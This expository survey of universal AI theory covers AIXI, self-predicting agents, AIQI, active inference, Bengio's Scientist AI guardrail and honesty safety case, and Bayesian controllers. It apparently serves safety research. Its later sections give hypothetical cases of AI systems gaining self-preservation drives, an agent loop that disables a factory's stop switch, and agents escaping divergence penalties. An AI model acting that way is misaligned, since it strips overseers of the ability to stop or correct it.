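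They then improve the simple program step by step. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple program cannot learn this, but a version that remembers two steps can. In another environment, a playground slide, the agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for then sliding down. A program that looks only at the next reward will rest, apart from occasional random actions, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Memory and planning raise the score because they help in many environments, and the measure needs no separate test for either.

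The score depends on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A very complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The score is also meant to reflect good judgment rather than luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who offers a player banknotes one at a time. The player has learned that saying "yes" wins the note, but doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A dull player who says "no" survives. But saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice, because it would succeed in most of the simple environments that fit the player's experience.

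AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same universal computer as the measure, because a policy's score is its value in the universal mixture and AIXI is the policy that maximizes this value. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. The top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Whether AIXI is intelligent depends on how well the measure captures what people mean by intelligence.

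One reason to doubt this view is that the ranking of agents depends on how environments are weighted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor. Anyone who agrees still has to choose other weights. Even the universal weights depend on the choice of universal computer. Legg and Hutter hoped this would matter little for highly capable agents if the computer was simple, but they had no proof. The measure is also hard to use as a test because it is computable only in the limit, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

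Hutter expects much more of AIXI than the theorems establish. He thinks logical reasoning would emerge because it helps an agent collect reward, though AIXI's design contains no logic. He expects AIXI to be creative for the same reason, but grants that nobody has formalized or proved this.

### Universal AI as an upper limit

In June 2026, Genewein and 13 coauthors, including Hutter and Legg, used this theory to think about the future of AI. Most of the 14 were at Google DeepMind. They place systems on a single scale of intelligence, which the Legg-Hutter score makes precise. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a yardstick for ASI, they suggest tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology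 of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale, and real systems can approach it only from below.

The limit applies to learning algorithms. A language model trained on much of the internet would easily beat an AIXI that had observed nothing, so a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialized system might do better on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues maintain that AIXI must eventually win as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks, and that it sets the limit on how efficiently any agent can learn from data. These claims follow from the definitions if one accepts the universal prior, but they do not show how close a computer could come to the limit or how much the remaining gap would matter.

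*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent learning from rewards, because its hypotheses are so general, but adds that a bad choice of universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally.

Genewein and colleagues relate this theory to current AI methods. Training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text. With enough data and computation, such training could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning. They leave open how far today's agents do this, either through the software around a model or through what the model has learned from rewards. They think the theory gives some reason to expect current methods to go a long way, but they say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

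They acknowledge the gap between the theory and what engineers do. Straightforward approximations to AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each modest improvement, and the theory has not been the main source of progress in AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which limits what an engine can do but does not explain how to build a modern one. A revised version of their report mentions some of the achievements of 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch. These results came from large trained networks, not from attempts to implement AIXI. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. AIXI's formula does its planning by exhaustive search.

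Another difficulty is that AIXI, even with unlimited computation, is best on average over all computable worlds, while people want systems that work well in this one. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. Restricting the agent to worlds that resemble ours would build in strong assumptions about which ones do. As a softer remedy, they suggest training a predictor on data from as many interesting sources as possible, so that it learns its prior from experience. They also cite recent proofs, including Kim and Lee's, that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does by planning.

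## The view that acting can be reduced to prediction

AIXI predicts with a mixture of environments and then searches every possible future for the best action. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible futures over ten steps. Some researchers think that a good enough predictor could make this search unnecessary. They propose that an agent should predict its own behavior, the return from each action, or the observations it prefers, and use that prediction to choose its actions.

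### Predicting one's own behavior

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces AIXI's search with a prediction of the agent's own actions. The agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture over policies it might be following. It updates the second mixture by Bayes' rule from its own actions.

For each action it could take, Self-AIXI estimates the return it would get if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best available, so it has to work out what those are, whereas Self-AIXI only has to predict what it will do. Self-AIXI still averages over many futures, but Catt and colleagues point out that the return from one's current behavior is usually easier to estimate than the return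 from perfect behavior.

The agent improves because, by its own estimates, the action it picks is at least as good as what its self-model predicted on average. That action enters the history, the self-model learns to predict it, and the next estimates assume better behavior later. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this with temporal-difference learning, which also improves its estimates gradually. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), people may plan similarly, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

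Self-prediction can also make an agent keep choosing a worse action. Suppose that on Legg and Hutter's playground slide, resting gives a reward of 0.3 per step, sliding down gives 1, and climbing gives nothing. Over two steps, climbing and then sliding yields 1, while resting twice yields 0.6. Self-AIXI may know all of this and still have a self-model that gives it only a 50 percent chance of sliding at the top. Climbing then scores 0.5 and resting 0.6, so the agent rests. At the top it would certainly slide, because sliding is the better choice there. But it never reaches the top, so it may never get the evidence that would correct its self-model.

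Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's under an assumption that excludes such cases. Roughly, the assumption is that no action leads to a situation where the agent falls much further short of the best value than it does on its usual path. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected shortfall may be at most about 1 percent larger. They conjectured that the assumption holds apart from exotic exceptions. A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there are a universal computer and a computable environment for which a self-predicting agent never converges to the optimal planner.

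Kim and Lee repaired the proof by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. The agent at the slide will eventually climb by chance, slide down and learn that it slides down after climbing. If its mixtures contain the true environment and its own policy, the modified Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of the best attainable value. The margin depends on how often it acts at random.

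### Predicting the return from each action

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment, whereas Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has none. AIQI predicts a single number for each action, the return, by learning from the returns that followed its earlier actions.

Kim and Lee first make the return easier to predict by cutting it off after H steps and rounding it down to one of M levels. Discounting keeps the omitted part small if H is large. With ten levels, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. The return to be predicted can then take only finitely many values.

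The next difficulty is that returns are delayed. If H is 3, an agent at step 13 can calculate the return from step 10, which depends on the rewards at steps 10, 11 and 12, but it cannot yet calculate the returns from steps 11 and 12. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 4, the history at step 13 contains the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9, each placed right after its action. The next return belongs to step 13, so forecasting it is ordinary sequence prediction. At step 14 the agent uses a version of the history with returns at steps 2, 6 and 10. It needs four predictors, one for each position in the cycle.

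Each of these predictors is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses called return-predictors. A return-predictor takes a history and an action and assigns a probability to every possible return. When the agent learns the actual return, it updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule. The agent scores each action by the average return that the mixture forecasts. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

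Suppose the mixture contains two return-predictors, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For action a, they forecast average returns of 0.3 and 0.9. For action b, they forecast 0.5 and 0.4. The scores are

a: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

b: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

so AIQI chooses b. If τ is 0.02, it takes b 99 percent of the time and a 1 percent of the time. Now suppose it takes a by chance, and the return turns out to be one to which the less trusted predictor had given four times as much probability as the other. The odds between them go from 4 to 1 to even. If the same choice came up again with the same forecasts, a would score 0.60 and b 0.45, and AIQI would choose a.

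### What AIQI's theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee proved that, for any margin ε above zero, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best value attainable from the history it has reached. Lattimore and Hutter's proof about deterministic policies rules out this guarantee for AIXI at margins below one quarter. With a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, AIQI needs to act at random only once in 10,000 steps. It also has to distinguish 10,000 levels of return, look 917 steps ahead and space the recorded returns 1,307 steps apart.

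The proof relies on the random actions to make the forecasts accurate, even for actions the agent rarely takes. Once the forecasts are accurate, no single change of action would raise the return by much. A better policy would have to differ from AIQI's through a series of such changes, and discounting limits how many of them matter. However, the proof gives no useful estimate of how long the forecasts take to become accurate enough. With two actions and the settings above, it needs a prediction error below 10^(−1,600) before the guarantee applies. The random actions will also eventually take the agent into any trap that stays one action away, a harm that this kind of optimality does not count.

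The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, which for AIXI means that the mixture gives the true environment positive weight. AIQI's hypotheses are about returns, which depend on its later actions as well as on the environment. Its mixture has to contain the true distribution of returns under its own policy. But that policy depends on the mixture, so the hypotheses have to include a correct description of the agent that uses them. Kim and Lee meet this condition with reflective oracles, idealized devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

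AIXI can learn to act well from another agent's experience, an ability AIQI lacks. Kim and Lee call a policy self-optimizing if its value approaches the best possible on histories that a different policy generated. Hutter's theorem covers this case too, so AIXI succeeds wherever any policy can, but AIQI may fail. Suppose AIQI learns about the slide from records of a child who slides down only half the time after climbing. The average return recorded for climbing is 0.5, against 0.6 for resting twice, so AIQI prefers to rest. AIXI learns from the same records that sliding gives a reward of 1, and it plans to climb and slide. AIQI fails here because the returns it forecasts depend on both what the world does and what the agent does next, and it cannot separate the two when the agent changes.

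The theorem supports the claim that prediction can replace planning, at least in the limit. It does not show that prediction can replace goals, because AIQI, like AIXI, still receives its reward from outside.

### How training on many tasks produces a Bayesian predictor

Self-AIXI and AIQI use exact mixtures over enormous classes of hypotheses, which no computer can calculate. Amortised inference approximates them. Developers train a neural network on many tasks in advance, so that a single pass through it gives roughly the forecast that Bayesian updating would give. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why the network learns to behave as if it followed Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it.

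Suppose a trainer has one coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time and another that lands heads 20 percent of the time. For each training sequence, the trainer picks a coin at random, tosses it repeatedly and shows the network the results but not the coin. The network forecasts every toss, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce its log loss. After one head, a Bayesian would give the 80 percent coin a probability of 0.8, and would forecast another head with probability

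0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The network never does this calculation. Because most sequences that begin with a head come from the 80 percent coin, 68 percent of them continue with a second head. A forecast of 0.68 has an average log loss of about 0.90 bits on that toss, compared with 1 bit for 0.5. After two heads, the best forecast is about 0.76, again the Bayesian forecast. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit the frequencies it encounters.

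The general argument takes one line. Let P(x) be the probability that the training process produces the sequence x. The expected log loss of a predictor π is

−Σ(x) P(x) log π(x)

and it is lowest when π equals P. Since P is the average of all the tasks, weighted by how often the trainer draws each one, it is a Bayesian mixture. The trainer's choice of tasks acts as the prior. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent P and that training finds the minimum. After training, the weights stay fixed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the network does its further learning through its activations alone, the temporary values that it computes as it reads a sequence.

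This works well on small problems. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on sources simple enough for exact Bayesian prediction. On coin tosses, the trained networks matched the exact forecasts, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. On a harder source, whose bias changed at unannounced times, the networks' total loss over 256 symbols differed from the exact method's by only about a hundredth of a bit. Networks can also be trained on rewards instead of log loss, and those trained this way on simple slot-machine problems learned Bayes-optimal play. Ortega and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns how to explore a new maze by training on many mazes, whereas training on one would teach it only that maze.

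If the training sequences are the outputs of random programs, the mixture is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such data. They limited the programs' length and running time, but the distribution of the data approaches Solomonoff's as those limits rise. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so they favored programs with some structure, which produced useful outputs 137 times as often. They also proved that many ways of favoring programs still give a universal prior. The trained networks did better on unrelated algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

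### What this suggests about pretrained models

Developers pretrain language models in a similar way, by minimizing log loss on recipes, proofs, code and many other kinds of text. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer a document's type from its opening. On this account, a model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt is doing approximate Bayesian updating, with its varied training data supplying the prior.

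Some of the evidence comes from compression, since a predictor that gives the actual data a higher probability can encode it in fewer bits. Genewein and colleagues describe a test of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. It compressed image data to 48.0 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the image format PNG, and speech to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is about 140 times that of the data, but they suggest that the model had learned patterns that are not specific to text.

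Other results count against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian's forecast should not drift in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to give heads a higher probability after the next toss ought to give it a higher probability now. Researchers found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models. Networks that match the exact Bayesian forecasts in training can also fail outside it. Researchers took networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The accuracy of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, collapsed, while that of the exact Bayesian method did not.

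The mathematical argument covers only a network that reaches the minimum loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) covers networks that come close. If a predictor's expected log loss over the whole sequence is only 0.01 bits higher than the exact mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over tasks by their prior weights, totals at most 0.007. But in a single task with weight w, the extra error can be on the order of 0.01/w. For a task with a weight of one in a million, that is around 10,000, while the exact mixture's total squared error is at most about 14.

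Li and Teng show how such a predictor can exist. It could guess at random for the next 10,000 symbols whenever it encounters an opening to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a million. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected added loss is at most 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01 bits. In a task that always begins with that opening, however, the predictor guesses at random 10,000 times. A predictor can therefore score well on average across many tasks and still predict very poorly on a rare one. The choice of universal computer, which adds only a constant to an exact predictor's loss, can also matter much more for an approximate one. If translating between two computers adds as many as ten bits to a program, the approximation error in Li and Teng's bound grows by a factor of about a million.

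Developers can protect a neglected family of tasks by giving it a larger share of the training data. With a share of 1 percent, the term that was 10,000 falls to about 1. Protecting tasks this way is harder for an agent than for a passive predictor, because an agent's own actions can lead to situations that nobody thought to include. A model trained on other people's behavior may also treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Still, networks can amortise some planning as well as inference. One network learned to predict a strong chess engine's evaluations and then played at the level of a human master without searching ahead, although the engine had searched to produce those evaluations.

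### Active inference

Self-AIXI and AIQI both receive rewards. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed to explain the brain, has no separate reward. In this theory, an agent's goals are expectations about what it will observe, and it acts to make them come true.

The theory builds on the free energy principle. According to this principle, any system that keeps itself organized over time behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its observations, using a model that expects the system to be in a good condition. The free energy of an observation o is

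F = −log p(o) + D

where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation. D measures how far the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the Bayesian posterior, and it is zero when they match. Perception reduces free energy by improving the beliefs. Action reduces it by producing observations that the model considers likely. For example, someone whose model expects a body temperature of 37 degrees can reduce the free energy of feeling cold by putting on a coat.

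The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If an agent only wants its predictions to come true, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, where it could always predict darkness correctly. People and animals don't do this. Defenders of the theory reply that an agent has optimistic expectations that evidence does not change, such as having a full stomach. As the agent gets hungrier in the dark room, its observations fit that expectation less and less, and it can correct this only by going out to eat.

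Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this reply makes it hard to explain how goals change. The expectation of drinking when thirsty has to persist despite contrary evidence, or a long thirst would teach the agent to expect thirst. But an agent that learns its water is contaminated has to stop expecting to drink it. The agent could have an exception for contaminated water, but it would need another for every other situation in which its goals ought to change.

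### Risk, ambiguity and preferred outcomes

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a different account of how an agent chooses. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, written G, and favors policies with a low score:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the agent's predicted observations under a policy are from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how poorly the agent expects its observations to indicate the hidden state of the world.

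Suppose an agent in a dark room would like to see food. Its preferences take the form of probabilities, 0.9 for seeing food and 0.1 for not seeing it. In the room, it is certain to see none. Outside there is fog, and food is there with probability 0.5. Whether or not food is there, the agent's eyes give the right answer 90 percent of the time. The scores, in bits, are:

| | Stay in the room | Go out in the fog |
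|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.47 |
| Expected free energy | 3.32 | 1.21 |

Going out has the lower score, although the room is perfectly predictable. If the preferences are reversed, so that the agent gives 0.9 to seeing no food, staying scores 0.15 and going out still scores 1.21. The agent then stays in the dark. Its predictions about the room and the fog are the same in both cases, so its preferences must explain why it leaves in the first case.

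Friston and colleagues call preferred outcomes "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior", which makes them a kind of belief. Junker and colleagues disagree, because standard versions of active inference store preferences separately from beliefs about the world and do not update them in the same way. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red and discovers that everything around it is blue. It comes to expect blue but still prefers red. Its preference therefore works as a desire, even though it has the mathematical form of a probability. On this reading, active inference adds goals to a predictor, much as a reward does, rather than turning goals into predictions.

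Expected free energy also doesn't follow from the free energy principle alone. Once the agent has fully updated its beliefs, D is zero and the free energy of an observation is −log p(o). If p(o) is given by the agent's preferences, this is 0.15 bits for seeing food and 3.32 bits for seeing none. Outside in the fog, the average is 1.74 bits, but the expected free energy is 1.21 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the information the agent expects to gain about whether food is there. Expected free energy subtracts this amount as a reward for learning, but keeping free energy low doesn't require subtracting it.

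An agent that minimized only the average free energy would have no preference between fog and clear weather, because on a clear day its chance of seeing food would still be 0.5 and the average would still be 1.74 bits. Expected free energy falls to 0.74 bits on the clear day, so an agent that minimizes it prefers to go out then. Unlike AIXI, it has this preference even if it can't use what it learns.

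## The view that prediction and action should be kept apart

Active inference gives an agent's goals the same mathematical form as its beliefs. Other researchers want to separate goals from beliefs by having one component predict and another decide. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018, proposes this because he fears what a highly capable system with its own goals might do. Theodore Papamarkou, a statistician, and his coauthors propose it on more practical grounds, since they think Bayesian methods require too much computation to build into a language model but are well suited to deciding how to use one.

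### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. They hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, so removing any one of these should prevent most of the ways people could lose control of a system. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities.

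By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that minimizes log loss has no such preference, because the evidence alone determines its best answer. It acquires one if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Sutton also denies that predicting text is a goal, but he considers this a weakness of language models, while Bengio sees the lack of a goal as an advantage.

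Bengio's first reason for withholding goals is that they are hard to specify. Nobody knows how to write a goal precisely enough to stop a very capable agent from satisfying its wording while violating its intent. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Imitating people is not a safe alternative, because a system that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Bengio and his coauthors do not know how likely a catastrophe is, but they think it would be severe enough to justify looking for another approach.

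Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and weights each by how well it fits and how short it is, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, averages over the theories, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Neural networks would approximate both parts through amortised inference.

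The game of Go shows why the world model and the inference machine might be worth separating. Its rules fit on one page, but playing it well takes a large network. Once a program has the rules, it can generate as many practice games as it needs. In the same way, the world model could produce synthetic examples for training the inference machine, which would then need only enough real data to identify the right theories.

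Finding those theories is the search problem that Deutsch's objection raised. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the search from theories human scientists have already proposed. This ensures that the system considers those theories, but does not guarantee that it finds better ones.

Scientist AI can serve as a guardrail for another AI that does pursue goals. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm by averaging over theories, and the system blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and an action is harmless under one but has a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm under the other. A system that settled on the first theory would estimate no risk, but the average is 10 percent, which is enough to block the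 action if the threshold is 1 percent.

### The 2026 safety case

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarized his approach as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the argument formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend on its prior, model class and data, and never on what the answers would bring about, though an honest predictor can still be wrong. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the formal argument in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

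Two design rules are meant to produce honesty. The first is that the training data must distinguish facts from claims. A record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. The predictor treats the truth of the claim as a separate, unobserved variable, so a user can ask whether the Earth is accelerating upward as well as what people say about it. Bengio and his coauthors list what the labeling process must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it.

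The second rule is that training must never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. For example, developers could not deploy two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that might favor a version that makes the world more predictable. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

If training reached its optimum, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior exactly. The main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training passes through on the way. It counts a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen factor, compared with a system that never answers. Group all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random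 initialization, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds because, after training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there is good reason to believe both R and C are small.

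The case for a small R is that serious harms require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, to cause such harm, would have to misjudge 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). This figure depends on independence, which the theorem does not assume. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one predictor in a million had the flaw, R would be at least one in a million.

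The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The safety case also depends on the assumptions that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards harm, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a deployment low. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee that the total risk stays low. If each answer may raise the odds of harm by 1 percent and the increases compound, 500 answers could multiply the odds by about 145.

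Under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that works towards a harmful goal nobody gave it. The conclusion does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or agents that use the predictor as a component, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The argument concerns a design and has no experimental support yet. LawZero would also have to train such a predictor from scratch, since starting from an existing language model would bring back the imitation of people.

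### A Bayesian controller for ordinary language models

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) leave language models unchanged and add a Bayesian controller that decides which model or tool to call and when to stop. The controller assigns probabilities to only a few things that matter for the task, such as whether code will pass its tests or which of three faults caused an outage. It treats each message from a model as noisy evidence and requests another only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

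Suppose a language model has written a function. Shipping faulty code costs 10, a perfect test costs 1, and repairing a fault that the test has located costs 2. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected costs are

ship now: 10p

test first: 1 + 2p

Testing has a lower average loss than shipping when p is above 1/8. At p = 0.1, the average loss is 1.0 for shipping and 1.2 for testing, so the controller should ship.

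A cheaper tool might change that decision. Suppose a static checker, which examines code without running it, flags 60 percent of faulty functions and 10 percent of sound ones. A warning multiplies the odds of a fault by 6, which raises p from 0.1 to 0.4. Testing then costs 1.8 and shipping 4, so the controller should test. If the checker gives no warning, p falls to about 0.047 and the controller should ship, at an expected cost of 0.47. Warnings come 15 percent of the time, so the average cost with the checker is

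0.15 × 1.8 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.67

compared with 1.0 without it. The controller should therefore run the checker if it costs less than 0.33. That figure is the value of the checker's information. As with AIXI's slot machine, it comes from being able to act on the result.

These calculations go wrong if the controller counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a function has an even chance of being faulty, and a reviewing model approves 90 percent of sound code and 54 percent of faulty code. One approval lowers the probability of a fault to 0.375, and the controller should test the function. If the controller asks the same model five times and treats the five approvals as independent, the probability falls to 0.07 and the controller ships the function. If the four extra answers contain no new information, shipping has an expected cost of 3.75, compared with 1.75 for testing. Papamarkou and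 colleagues reduce this risk by raising each message's likelihood to a power that reflects the source's reliability. In this example, an exponent of 1/5 would restore the correct probability of 0.375, but in practice the controller has to learn the exponents from past tasks.

### Why not make the language model Bayesian?

A fully Bayesian language model would maintain a probability distribution over its parameters and average its predictions over that distribution. Papamarkou and his coauthors think this would require an impractical amount of computation without a major breakthrough. They also cite an argument that such distributions represent ignorance poorly in very large networks, and evidence that existing models' forecasts drift in ways a Bayesian's should not.

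Another difficulty is that a language model's probabilities describe the next token, while a controller needs the probability that the task will fail. A model may split its probability between starting an answer with "Paris" and with "The capital", even when every likely answer names the same city. It may also assign high probability to every line of a function that has a good chance of failing. The controller can estimate the probability of failure by comparing the model's past messages with how those tasks turned out.

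Papamarkou and his coauthors consider several alternatives. One is to train the language model itself by Bayesian methods, which researchers have been trying to do with neural networks since the early 1990s. Even if this succeeded, something would still have to weigh the consequences of each action, so the controller would remain useful. Another option is to let the language model run the process itself, guided by prompts and fixed workflows. Papamarkou and his coauthors concede that this works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that systems need an explicit Bayesian layer to do better. Reinforcement learning and worst-case methods can also choose actions without an explicit set of beliefs. A controller with explicit beliefs should have the greatest advantage when tasks are long, some errors do more harm than others, and the system has to decide when to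 stop or ask a person. So far, the case for this advantage rests on decision theory. Papamarkou and his coauthors describe their own examples as "suggestive starting points" and call for benchmarks to test them.

### Does a predictor in a loop become an agent?

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. It lists the available actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each will achieve some goal, carries out the most promising one and includes the result in the next query. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, works similarly. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build such a loop around Scientist AI, even by accident. The program would add a goal and the ability to act to the predictor's intelligence. This would work even if the predictor had no memory between queries, because the program could store the history.

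The reply in the safety case is that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not. The system's goal is written in code that people can inspect, and a copy of the predictor can serve as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues use the same division between the predictor and the program around it to answer the worry that a system without agency could not compete. They argue that the program could search databases or run experiments.

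This reply makes hidden goals less likely if the safety case is sound, but it does not make the visible goal safe. Suppose the program uses the predictor to find the action most likely to keep a factory running, and that action is disabling the switch that lets managers stop it. An honest predictor will give that action the highest probability of success. Only the guardrail can then stop the program from taking it, and the theorem does not cover the safety of such combined systems.

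The objection matters less for Papamarkou's proposal, in which the controller is meant to be an agent and its operators set its costs and utilities. The underlying language models might still have learned unwanted tendencies, such as telling users what they like to hear. The controller can give a biased model less weight after enough outcomes, but it cannot correct for a bias that has not yet appeared in them.

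### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a single answer can affect the world. Suppose that a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if a trusted system publishes a forecast of 5 percent. If the system publishes 90 percent instead, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure becomes 90 percent. A published forecast q is consistent when

q = P(failure | the system publishes q)

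and both 5 and 90 percent meet this condition. The goal of accuracy does not favor either one, so a predictor that chose between them could decide the fate of the bank without ever making an inaccurate forecast.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. That removes the choice, but the forecast may be wrong in the real world once people have read it. For instance, a forecast of a traffic jam may send drivers to another road.

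The 2026 paper has a different solution. The predictor estimates the chance of failure for each forecast the system might publish, and the surrounding program chooses among the consistent forecasts by an explicit rule, such as preferring the least harmful. For the bank, the program would publish 5 percent. The forecast still has influence, but the people who write the rule decide how to use that influence.

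Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If the chance of a jam is 80 percent after any forecast of 50 percent or less, and 10 percent after any higher one, every forecast will be wrong. The program would then publish 50 percent, the forecast with the smallest error, and miss by 30 percentage points.

Like AIXI, a Bayesian controller can also fail to correct a mistaken belief, because if it never calls a tool that it considers unreliable, it gets no new evidence about that tool. Papamarkou and his coauthors propose that the controller carry its beliefs about each tool from task to task and weigh the value of retrying a tool it doubts.

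### Keeping an agent close to a predictor

Many developers combine prediction and action in another way. They start with a language model that only predicts text, train it further on rewards, and penalize it for moving too far from the original predictor. They hope that an agent that stays close to a model of human behavior will not do anything people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty can fail when the predictor is Bayesian. Bengio and Hutter worked on the paper together, although they disagree about whether to build agents.

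The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the agent and its probability under the predictor, averaged over the agent's own behavior. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of about 10 bits from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the people themselves. A limit of 10 bits on divergence from the predictor would therefore allow the agent to take an action that people never take.

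Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When something happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the highest attainable reward while diverging only slightly from the predictor. The divergence is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new event and the target level of reward. This bound does not depend on how well the people in the training data behaved.

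The proof uses the breadth of the universal prior. For every hypothesis about how people act, the mixture also contains a variant in which they act that way until the event occurs and maximize reward afterwards. Data from before the event fit both equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can follow it with a divergence of about 20 bits. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

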